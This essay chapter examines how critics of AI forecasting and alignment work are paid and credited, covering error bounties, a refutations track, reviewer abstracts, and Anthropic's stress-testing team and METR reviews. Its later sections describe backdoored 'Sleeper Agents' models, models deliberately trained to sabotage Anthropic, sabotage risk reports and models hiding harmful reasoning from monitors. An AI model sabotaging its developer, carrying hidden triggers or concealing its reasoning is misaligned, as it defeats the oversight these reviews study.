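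Part of the AI 2027 scenario rested on a model of when a company would build a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best human engineers can do, faster and at lower cost. Peter Johnson objected that the model assumed such rapidly accelerating progress that the starting point hardly mattered, and that even "a sloth with an abacus" would lead to advanced AI within a few years. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the team conceded that it had built this part in a "quick-and-dirty" way but defended the trend.

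In June a writer called titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, had checked a draft for factual errors. Among other faults, titotal had found a bug in how the model calculated how much AI would speed up AI research. The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

Fixing that bug alone delayed the model's median date by about nine months. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* reports that all the corrections together, including a few small ones by the team, moved the median under Lifland's estimates from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent. For $1,000, the team found reasons to move a central forecast by 27 months, whereas Open Philanthropy's six prizes did little to change its judges' views.

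The bounty was easier to judge, because both sides can recognise a bug in published code. titotal's larger complaint was that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it. The team rejected this, arguing that an imperfect model is better than intuition alone. A bounty for errors could not settle that dispute. It is also unclear whether the money prompted either critique, since titotal and Johnson might have written them without payment.

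The team also had to judge criticism of its own work. Lifland first replied that titotal's points were not strong enough to move the team's overall median significantly, then edited the comment to say that they plausibly would. He corrected himself in public, but a less scrupulous author could have stood by the first answer to avoid paying. The ERROR programme, which pays people to find mistakes in published science, avoids this conflict of interest because someone other than the paper's authors pays.

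A bet can also avoid this problem. Diego Basch bet the team $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028, with an outsider to decide who had won. A critic who wins a bet gets paid even if the authors never admit she was right, but she has to risk her own money and may wait years for the result. The lie-detector dispute could end much sooner, because the critic has already described the experiment that would settle it.

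## Can criticism be made to count toward a career?

A $500 bounty pays for some of a critic's time but does little to help her get her next job or grant. Hiring and grant committees usually look for work that carries the applicant's name, appeared in a venue they have heard of, and will still be citable in ten years, and critiques seldom meet all three conditions.

| Form of criticism | Lasting, citable record | Venue a committee would know | Critic's name |
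|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on a draft | No | No | At most a line of thanks |
| Conference review | At some conferences | Yes, but the review is not a publication | No |
| Forum post | A web page | Mostly within the field | Yes, or a pseudonym |
| Published refutation | Yes | Yes, if a good venue accepts it | Yes |

The founders of the Alignment Journal say that even workshop papers don't count as the formal publications that careers depend on. They add that experts generally get no reward for informal review, because academic institutions don't recognise it.

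*Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, is a typical case. It examines the code and experiments behind an ICLR paper, which had argued that training a model on human feedback can unintentionally teach it to mislead people, and questions much of the evidence. The post may well impress an alignment funder who reads LessWrong, but a university committee would probably give a forum post less credit than the conference paper it criticizes.

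### A track for refutations

In 2025 Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR open a "Refutations and Critiques" track with the same prestige as their other tracks. Each conference would link accepted critiques to the papers they criticised, much as journals attach corrections.

The track would accept failed reproductions, but its proposers avoided the word "reproducibility" in the name because a result can be reproducible and still mislead. Several prominent papers predicted that generative models would degrade quickly as they learned from one another's output. The prediction followed from an assumption that each new model trains only on the previous model's output. When later researchers kept real data in the mix, they found little or no degradation. Repeating the original experiments would have confirmed their results. Other papers are too vague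 to refute. Nicholas Carlini complained that the inventors of InstaHide, a privacy method, had never defined "private", so nobody could disprove their claim that the method was private.

Reviewers on the track would ask whether a critique is correct, whether it concerns a central claim, whether it helps future research, and how influential the criticised work is. They would reject nitpicking, personal attacks and papers that only dispute who deserves credit for an idea. The last rule could exclude one of the proposal's own motivating examples, Francesco Orabona's objection that the main contribution of a prizewinning paper was eight years old.

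Conferences already publish some refutations in their main tracks and occasionally give them awards, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such papers have a harder time in review. Reviewers who never cared about the original paper find its refutation dull, and reviewers with ties to the original may oppose it. One critic sent his work to the journal TMLR because it explicitly invites reproducibility studies, and still had to argue forcefully against indifferent reviewers. NeurIPS set a precedent for a separate track in 2021, when it created one for datasets and benchmarks because researchers had too little incentive to publish that kind of work.

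The criticised authors would get a chance to respond, and the conference would probably invite them into the review in some special capacity, which the proposal doesn't specify. They know the work better than anyone but also have the strongest motive to get the critique rejected, so letting them reply but not vote seems the obvious arrangement.

The proposers acknowledge that the track could attract frivolous or hostile submissions, or organised campaigns against highly cited researchers. Refutations can also be wrong. Critics of one defence against adversarial examples said it wasn't robust, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise the claim.

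### The sample submission

Three members of the team wrote a critique to show what they had in mind. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) examines a paper on min-p, a method for picking each next word from a language model's probabilities. The min-p paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, and the organisers selected it for a talk. Min-p's inventors said that it produced better and more varied text than the usual methods.

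The inventors had asked people to score samples of text, and reported that min-p "consistently" beat a standard method across all settings. The critics found in the published data that participants had also scored a second standard method. Those scores, a third of the total, did not appear in the paper. The inventors had also pooled every setting into a single test, including some where they had tuned the rival method badly.

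Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 comparisons using the settings that min-p's inventors had told them to focus on. Min-p did significantly better in five. But even if min-p had no advantage, 12 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. After the critics corrected for this, one of the 12 results remained significant.

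They also tested the methods on a mathematics benchmark, using about 6,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. When they tried the same number of settings for each method, min-p had no consistent advantage.

The paper had also claimed that tens of thousands of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub used min-p, and that these projects had 1.1 million stars from users. Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post with the same title, recalls adding up the stars of eight major projects and getting about 453,000. One of the inventors explained that they had searched GitHub for "min-p", which also turns up unrelated projects. They withdrew the figures, which a reviewer and the area chair had cited as evidence of the paper's impact.

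The critics found most of the faults in the min-p paper by comparing its claims with its data. Rerunning the inventors' analysis would have given the inventors' answer. The investigation took far longer than the 20 hours assumed for the lie-detector critique. It began after a Stanford student had spent three months trying to improve on min-p and concluded that he could make any method win by choosing which results to present.

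The exchange also shows why criticised authors need a part in the process. Here they pointed out that the critics had used a prompt format meant for only one family of models, although the critics had copied it from the authors' own notebook. When the critics ran everything again, the results changed little, but min-p now came out ahead on two of 12 models.

### What NeurIPS adopted

NeurIPS published Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal as a position paper in 2025, but no conference appears to have created the track. NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page lists calls for main-track papers, evaluations and datasets, position papers and reproducibility papers, but not refutations. A position paper is a poor substitute because ICML wants its position papers to argue for what should be done, usually across the whole field, which hardly suits an objection to one experiment.

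The closest thing to the proposed track is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which became an official part of NeurIPS in 2026. Joelle Pineau started it in 2018 as an experiment in getting researchers, many of them students, to repeat published work. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announcement says that the field's usual novelty standard doesn't easily reward such studies, so the organisers had to build recognition for them. They began by publishing the reports in a specialist journal, moved to TMLR in 2023, and held their own conference at Princeton in 2025.

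According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, a paper can enter the 2026 track only after TMLR has accepted it and certified it as reproducibility work. Its authors or a TMLR area chair can then put it forward, and a committee checks that it fits the track but does not repeat the full review. The authors get a TMLR publication and a presentation at NeurIPS, but the paper does not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings.

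MLRC (2026) accepted 16 papers for presentation in Sydney on 10 December. NeurIPS (2026) selected 88 papers for a similar track that brings ordinary journal articles to the conference. At least four of the 16 MLRC papers concern interpretability, so the MLRC track already covers work close to alignment. Two teams reproduced the same interpretability paper, and another two reproduced the same fairness paper. Such duplication is to be expected when volunteers don't coordinate, although two independent checks of a paper are worth more than one.

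The min-p critique, the sample submission for the proposed track, is also among the 16, and it won an Outstanding Paper Award. It therefore earned about as much credit without the track as the track could have given it, which supports the view that existing venues are enough. But the critique qualified because it had data to reanalyse and code to run, and many critiques have neither.

A reproducibility track leaves out a lot of criticism. In the lie detector example, the student whose replication caught 71 lies instead of 96 could submit that result. The critic who argued that the detector picks up the experimenters' instruction could not submit her argument alone, because a submission's central focus has to be reproducibility, and even if she is right, a perfect replication would catch 96 lies again. She could submit if she ran the experiment she proposed, since the track welcomes tests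 of whether a finding holds in new settings. But a critic of an essay about how future systems might deceive their makers would have no experiment to run, and so could not submit.

The 2026 track also covered only claims published since 2025. This excluded older work that later research depends on, such as the 2020 OpenAI formula that went uncorrected for about four years.

The Alignment Journal solicits refutations, impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, and failed attempts to formalise an idea if the author can explain the failure. It publishes a permanent, citable version of each paper, so a theorist who refutes a theorem there can list the paper on a CV. But few committees outside the field will have heard of the journal yet.

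### Reviewer abstracts

Most criticism in peer review never becomes a paper of its own. The Alignment Journal aims to credit some of it by printing a reviewer abstract beside the authors' abstract. One of the reviewers writes it and can draw on everything the others said. The ODYSSEY organisers tried the idea first in their proceedings, asking for 150 to 500 words on a paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. They told reviewers to describe a fault instead of calling something weak, and to leave the overall verdict to readers.

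Abram Demski, whose research agenda the volunteers had reviewed in 2021, wrote one of the ODYSSEY papers. It concerns updateless decision theory, roughly the idea that an agent should follow the plan it would have chosen before learning which situation it is in. Demski asked when such an agent would trust itself enough not to rewrite its own way of deciding. He wrote in the abstract that earlier results were unsatisfying because they relied on strong assumptions.

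Daniel Herrmann wrote and signed the reviewer abstract. He thought Demski's more important contribution might be defining a fair decision problem as one that penalises an agent only for its decisions. But he warned that the new theorems also rely on strong assumptions, and that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". A reader with half an hour to spare learns more from this abstract than from knowing that the paper was good enough to publish.

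Authors don't have to endorse the reviewer abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't get the wording changed, so the editor has a reason to look for a compromise. Rejected papers get no reviewer abstract, which is a larger gap. A reviewer who finds a fatal error in a proof has done the most valuable work a reviewer can do, but has no public record of it. The journal would let her adapt her comments and post them elsewhere, though signing them would give up her anonymity.

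### Credit needs a name

The founders of the Alignment Journal recognize that anonymity lets reviewers, especially junior ones, speak honestly without fear of reprisal, but also lets them do careless work or get a good paper rejected without anyone finding out. Their tentative compromise is to name reviewers by default, but only once the journal has accepted the paper.

Suppose that signing a review, however harsh, is worth 15 hours of work to a critic's career, and that a resentful funder would set her back 900 hours, as in the earlier example. If a mild review has a 1 per cent chance of causing resentment, the expected loss from signing is nine hours, which is less than the 15 she gains, so she signs. If a harsh review has a 3 per cent chance, the expected loss is 27 hours, so she doesn't. Where signing is optional, readers will therefore see names mostly on the milder reviews. Making signing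 compulsory doesn't solve the problem, because a reviewer who expects to be harsh can soften the report or decline the invitation.

The journal's rule deals with this better than either extreme, because a harsh review normally stays anonymous unless the editors overrule it.

The founders published three ODYSSEY reviewer abstracts as examples, and they don't fit the prediction. Herrmann's and Rif Saurous's are signed, and both list several limitations. Saurous complains that a paper on scaling has too much algebra for the intuition it provides and doesn't explain its most surprising result. The unsigned abstract is the gentlest. Its sharpest remark is that the main result is a "fairly straightforward extension" of what was known. But it reviews a paper co-written by Scott Aaronson, a prominent computer scientist, and the reviewer may have had that in mind. Three examples can't settle the question,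 especially when the founders chose them and the papers' authors had accepted all three.

Schaeffer's experience supports the prediction more strongly, although it is one person's account. He was reluctant to name the people who helped with the min-p critique because questioning published work "carries a high cost with almost no personal upside". His helpers therefore went without credit for their own protection.

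Schaeffer now has an award for a critique, but he learned early that criticism could endanger his career. As a junior researcher he failed to reproduce celebrated work that linked artificial neural networks to the brain, and people accused him of incompetence. He submitted his refutation to NeurIPS only after his adviser had thrown him out of the lab and he believed that he had no future in research. When it came out, more than a dozen people told him privately that they had failed to reproduce the work too.

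One way around the conflict is to reward critics without identifying them to the authors they criticise. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (Shaochen Zhong, 2026) proposes that conferences share a system of points. In the paper's example, a standard review might earn one point, and recognition as an outstanding reviewer might earn three more. Reviewers could spend five points to skip an assignment or 100 on free conference registration. A reviewer who did four standard reviews per conference would need 25 conferences to earn free registration. But an author could spend 50 points on an extra expert for a disputed paper, and that expert would earn all 50.

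Points would save a reviewer time and money, but an employer couldn't use them to judge how well she thinks. At her request, a journal could confirm to a hiring committee that its editors rated her reviews as excellent, without naming the papers. Authors can still ask an AI model to guess from a report's style who wrote it. The Alignment Journal's founders say they may help reviewers disguise their writing if this becomes a problem.

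### Fault-finding for show

If refutations advance careers, some researchers will look for faults that aren't there. Suppose critics check 100 prominent papers, ten of which contain a serious flaw. They find nine of the ten, and wrongly report a flaw in 5 per cent of the 90 sound papers. About a third of their refutations are false. If the hope of an award makes them less careful and the rate of false reports doubles to 10 per cent, half are false. Reviewers would catch some of the false refutations, but the same overworked reviewers let the original flaws through.

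The proposed criteria could make this worse. Judging a critique by the influence of its target encourages critics to choose famous papers, which already attract the most scrutiny. Judging it by how much it changes people's beliefs encourages them to overstate their case. The statistics in the sample submission are careful, but its title includes the word "exaggeration", which seems to conflict with the rule that critics should write about the research and not the people.

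A track that publishes only refutations also offers nothing to a critic who spends three months on a paper and finds that it holds up. NeurIPS's reproducibility track handles this better because it treats confirmations and failures as equally valuable, so a critic who can publish either result has less reason to prefer one.

A refutations track could get the same benefit by accepting plans instead of results. A critic would say which claim she intended to test, how she would test it and what result would count against it, and reviewers would decide whether the question was important enough before anybody knew the answer. She could propose, for example, to test the lie detector on lies nobody had told the model to tell, and the conference would publish her paper whether or not the detector caught them.

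## Do salaried red teams find what volunteers miss?

Conferences and prize contests reward critics for one piece of work at a time. An employer can pay a critic for months of checking, whatever she finds, and can show her material that no volunteer would be allowed to see.

Reviewers' time matters most when the work they are checking is long and complicated. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took about six months to write its first full assessment of whether a model might commit sabotage. Sam Bowman, who co-wrote it, recalled in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) that most of the last several months went to gathering information by talking to hundreds of people. Few volunteers could check such a document in their spare time.

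A full-time critic also has to learn the background only once. Suppose it takes 200 hours to understand how a company trains and monitors its models, and 100 hours to review each report. Four volunteers who review one report each will spend 1,200 hours in total, while one employee who reviews all four reports will spend 600.

Some checks are impossible without inside access. Researchers at Anthropic tested whether the company's audits of new models would expose one that was trying to harm the company. They trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage Anthropic, for example by deleting data or making damaging changes to code. An outsider could have thought of this test but not run it, because Anthropic doesn't give the public its internal models.

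A salaried critic also gets paid when she finds nothing wrong. If she spent a month on the lie detector and concluded that it works, a contest would probably give her nothing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts the general case for professional critics, writing in a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the public benefits from having people whose job is to scrutinise AI companies.

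### Critics on the company's payroll

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger announced Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which had two other members. The team was to red-team the company's alignment techniques and evaluations, and show by experiment how they could fail. It would examine whether Anthropic's routine tests for dangerous models, and the company's promises about what to do with the results, were good enough, but it would not run those tests itself. If Anthropic adopted the lie detector, other staff would measure how many lies it caught, and Hubinger's team would ask whether a good score was a sound reason to release a model.

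In a talk that October, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2024), he described the team's formal role under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary commitments on catastrophic risks. Other staff write reports on what a model can do and which safeguards it needs. The stress-testing team then looks for holes in those reports as a "second line of defense". Its comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision, so the team can advise against releasing a model but can't stop the release.

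Much of the team's published work uses what it calls model organisms, by analogy with laboratory mice. Researchers deliberately build a model with a fault so that they can study the fault and test remedies. In "Sleeper Agents", they trained models to put security holes in computer code when the models took the date to be the following year. Further training to make the models helpful, honest and harmless didn't remove the hidden behaviour. The result exposed a weakness in methods that Anthropic itself relied on, but it didn't show how likely a model is to become deceptive without being trained to.

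The team's most direct criticism of Anthropic's own safety argument came in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of taking harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. Daniel Ziegler and Hubinger reviewed the argument for the stress-testing team, and Anthropic published their review alongside the report. They had the same information as Bowman and colleagues, checked the report's facts and repeated much of the analysis. They accepted the risk estimate but doubted some of the arguments and evidence behind it.

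Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with this review and with another by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. They did not accept every objection, and they published with some disputes unresolved because they thought waiting for agreement would take too long. The reviews led them to substantially revise their account of how a model might cause harm, and supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models to reason in writing before they answer. Anthropic's staff look for signs of sabotage partly by reading this reasoning. The report, which Anthropic (2025) published with some passages removed, acknowledges that earlier training had probably discouraged models from revealing harmful information there.

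The pilot was a weak test of the team's influence. Opus 4 was below the level of ability at which Anthropic's policy would have required such a report, so no decision about the model depended on the outcome. The public also saw only part of the team's criticism. Anthropic gave METR the team's separate report on the evidence that Opus 4 was below that level, but did not publish it with the main report.

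Confidentiality also limits what the team can tell other critics. On LessWrong, Hubinger (evhub) invited people to tell him what Anthropic should do differently, because finding the company's safety mistakes was one of his team's core duties. He promised to read every answer but expected to reply to few or none, to avoid revealing anything private. A volunteer who sent him a good objection might never learn whether Anthropic had acted on it or already had an answer.

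### Critics from outside

METR's first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the same pilot report. METR's staff read the unredacted report, saw a draft of the stress-testing team's review and interviewed Anthropic employees. Anthropic also asked them whether its redactions were justified. Bowman said it took several attempts to work out what METR should ask for and how to share it. METR disagreed on some details but accepted that the risk was very low.

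Outside reviewers can add their own evidence. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it drew on its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete and on early results from tests it had not released.

METR's reviews became more critical in 2026. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It then published an updated review alongside the original, because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along agreed lines. This is the clearest sign that METR's criticism can change what Anthropic publishes, although rewriting an argument is easier than changing how the company builds its models.

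In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR may not agree for long, because Anthropic keeps making its models more capable.

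The review also contains the best evidence that paid critics with access can find what volunteers miss. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A volunteer, however careful, would have had only the public evidence.

Two weeks later METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its staff had much more information because they had read a private version of the report and extensive other data that Anthropic had not released. They again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed a threshold that the company had set as an early warning that AI was speeding up AI research.

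The two autumn reviews also differed in how much control Anthropic had over publication. Anthropic could remove any passage from the October review or veto the whole review. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic commented. Anthropic could remove only non-public information from the November review, and METR could tell readers if Anthropic had removed anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material.

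A veto can make a favourable review less reassuring even if the company never uses it. Suppose a safety plan has a 10 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, and reviewers would find such a flaw 60 per cent of the time and never report one that isn't there. If they publish everything they find and report no flaw, the chance of one falls to 4.3 per cent. If the company would block half of all damaging findings, a review that reports no flaw lowers the chance only to 7.2 per cent. METR's right to disclose redactions lets readers tell these cases apart.

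### How independent METR is

METR does not charge the companies it reviews. According to its "About" page, it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. It does use a lot of free access to the companies' models. Some of its money comes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the few funders that much of the field depends on.

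These rules prevent Anthropic from cutting METR's income over a review it dislikes, but they don't address friendships between staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest, and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the same standard.

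Meeting that standard would make it harder to find people who understand the work. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in a forum post (as elizabethbarnes) that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. METR therefore has to compete with those companies for staff. In such a small field, many of the people they all want to hire will already know one another. METR could at least require each reviewer to publish any close relationships with the company's staff and to wait a year or two before taking a job there.

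Gyges also considers METR too small, and objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. The second objection is hard to answer, because METR needs Anthropic's permission to see anything private. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but those supervisors get their authority from a government.

The published reviews suggest that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic, which counts against the stronger claim that its scrutiny is empty. But METR still concluded in its autumn reviews that the risk was low, so those reviews can't show what would happen if, shortly before an important release, METR told Anthropic that the risk was high.

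Anthropic has since started giving METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It wants evaluators to see this unpublished material and publish their conclusions. Evaluators must have expertise, hold no equity in the company and be financially and operationally independent of it. Working beside Anthropic's staff every day will give METR's reviewers a better view of the company, but it may strengthen the social ties that worry Gyges.

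Private access also creates a problem for readers, who have to defer to reviewers when nobody else can see the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards this way. Companies do not yet make structured claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way of measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A bank audit works because both sides know how to count the money, but METR's reviewers have to help develop the methods of assessment while they use them.

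### A critique from government researchers

Staff of a public body can criticise alignment research without depending on a company or a donor for their pay. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. All 12 authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI.

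They compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In their view, ape-language researchers were too quick to attribute human traits to animals, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and never developed a strong theory of what they were testing. They urged AI scheming researchers to avoid the same mistakes and proposed practical ways to do so.

A famous ape-language project shows why these faults are hard to see from outside. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had a chimpanzee named Nim taught to sign, hoping to show that an ape could form sentences. When he studied the videotapes, he concluded that Nim had largely been copying his teachers. Terrace had a strong motive to conclude the opposite, but his access to the tapes let him see the copying.

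The critique of the lie detector raised a similar doubt about lies told on instruction. A researcher who sees a model deceive someone must ask whether the prompt or training led it to do so, and what it would have done otherwise.

Hubinger's account of model organisms offers a partial defence. A biologist can give mice a disease without claiming that wild mice have it, and a researcher who trains a model to deceive may only want to know whether existing safety methods would work on it. But the demand for a better theory still applies, because somebody has to explain why the artificial case resembles the one people fear. AXRP's *39* (2024), a podcast interview with Hubinger, partly covers whether "Sleeper Agents" is a proper model of deceptive alignment.

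Summerfield and colleagues found what others had missed without secret material, and anyone could have written a similar critique from published studies. But they were salaried and could share the work. Their institute also had little obvious reason to exaggerate the weaknesses, since it exists partly to study such risks. Most government researchers can't accept reviewing fees, so a salary may be the only practical way to pay them for criticism.

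### What the three arrangements allow

| | Stress-testing team | METR | UK AI Security Institute researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Internal models, data and colleagues | Whatever Anthropic agrees to share, including unpublished reports and data | Published studies, in the case of *Lessons from a Chimp* |
| **Independence** | Anthropic pays their salaries | No money from AI companies, but free use of models and close social ties | The British government pays their salaries |
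| **Freedom to publish** | They must protect Anthropic's private information | Anthropic can remove private information, and in October 2026 it could also veto a review | They need no company's permission to criticise published work |
| **Power to force a change** | They advise the people who decide | Publicity, for as long as Anthropic grants access | Publicity |

Access and independence tend to conflict. Nobody on Anthropic's stress-testing team could be an independent evaluator by the company's own criteria, because the company pays them all. The government researchers did not depend on the people they criticised, but their critique used no private evidence. METR has some access and some independence, on terms that Anthropic sets.

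None of these critics can make a company act. Their influence depends partly on what the company has promised to do when someone finds a serious problem, and companies can change their promises. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained in an exchange with Amodei that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Part of the stress-testing team's purpose is to show when a pause is necessary, and the team now has fewer commitments to cite when it does.

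METR could help measure how much its access adds by marking whether each objection in a review came from the public report, private documents or interviews. A funder could also pay several outside experts to review the public report before METR's review appeared. If the experts found most of METR's objections, the field could get much of the benefit from short commissions like Open Philanthropy's reviews of Carlsmith's report. If they missed the most serious ones, the case for permanent reviewers with private access would be much stronger.

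### Objections to full-time critics

An employer can keep critics away from its weakest points without censoring anything they write. It can leave a subject out of their remit, give them too few staff or consult them after it has decided. In the earlier calculation, putting half of the safety plan off limits would have the same effect as blocking half of the findings. If the team found nothing, the chance of a fatal flaw would be 7.2 per cent, but readers who didn't know about the restriction would put it at 4.3 per cent. Companies could reduce this problem by publishing the remit and a list of what the team asked to examine but couldn't.

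An internal team's successes can also make its later tests less informative. If Anthropic's researchers improve their methods until they can fix every deceptive model the team has built, those methods may work only on those models. Hubinger foresaw this when he announced the team, and expected to reserve some of the more natural examples for testing.

Full-time critics may also lose touch with research, which is why the founders of the Alignment Journal favour spending no more than a quarter of working hours on review. If the field's estimated 620 full-time technical researchers each spent 5 per cent of their time on criticism, they would put in as many hours as 31 full-time critics while keeping up with current methods.

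But part-time reviewing suits individual papers much better than a company's whole safety case. Anthropic could hardly show private data to 620 people, and most of them would lack the 200 hours of background knowledge assumed earlier. The founders' objection applies much less to the stress-testing team and METR, because they also run their own experiments. Working researchers could reasonably review most papers, while paid full-time staff examine the few documents on which companies base decisions about dangerous models.

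Some companies may prefer to use AI for this too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment. Such a review is cheap, and Anthropic can give Claude private material without showing it to outsiders. But a favourable verdict from one of Anthropic's models should carry very little weight as evidence that those models are trustworthy.

Salaried critics may also feel pressure to keep finding faults to justify their jobs. This pressure doesn't seem overwhelming in the reviews of Anthropic's reports, since both METR and the stress-testing team endorsed the pilot's conclusion about risk. They found something to criticise each time, as one would expect with a first attempt at a 60-page argument in a field with no settled methods. A company employee who has to work with the authors again next month may feel more pressure to be lenient. To discourage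 both biases, an employer could ask critics to put a probability on each problem they report and each claim they approve, then judge the critics a year or two later by how accurate those probabilities were.
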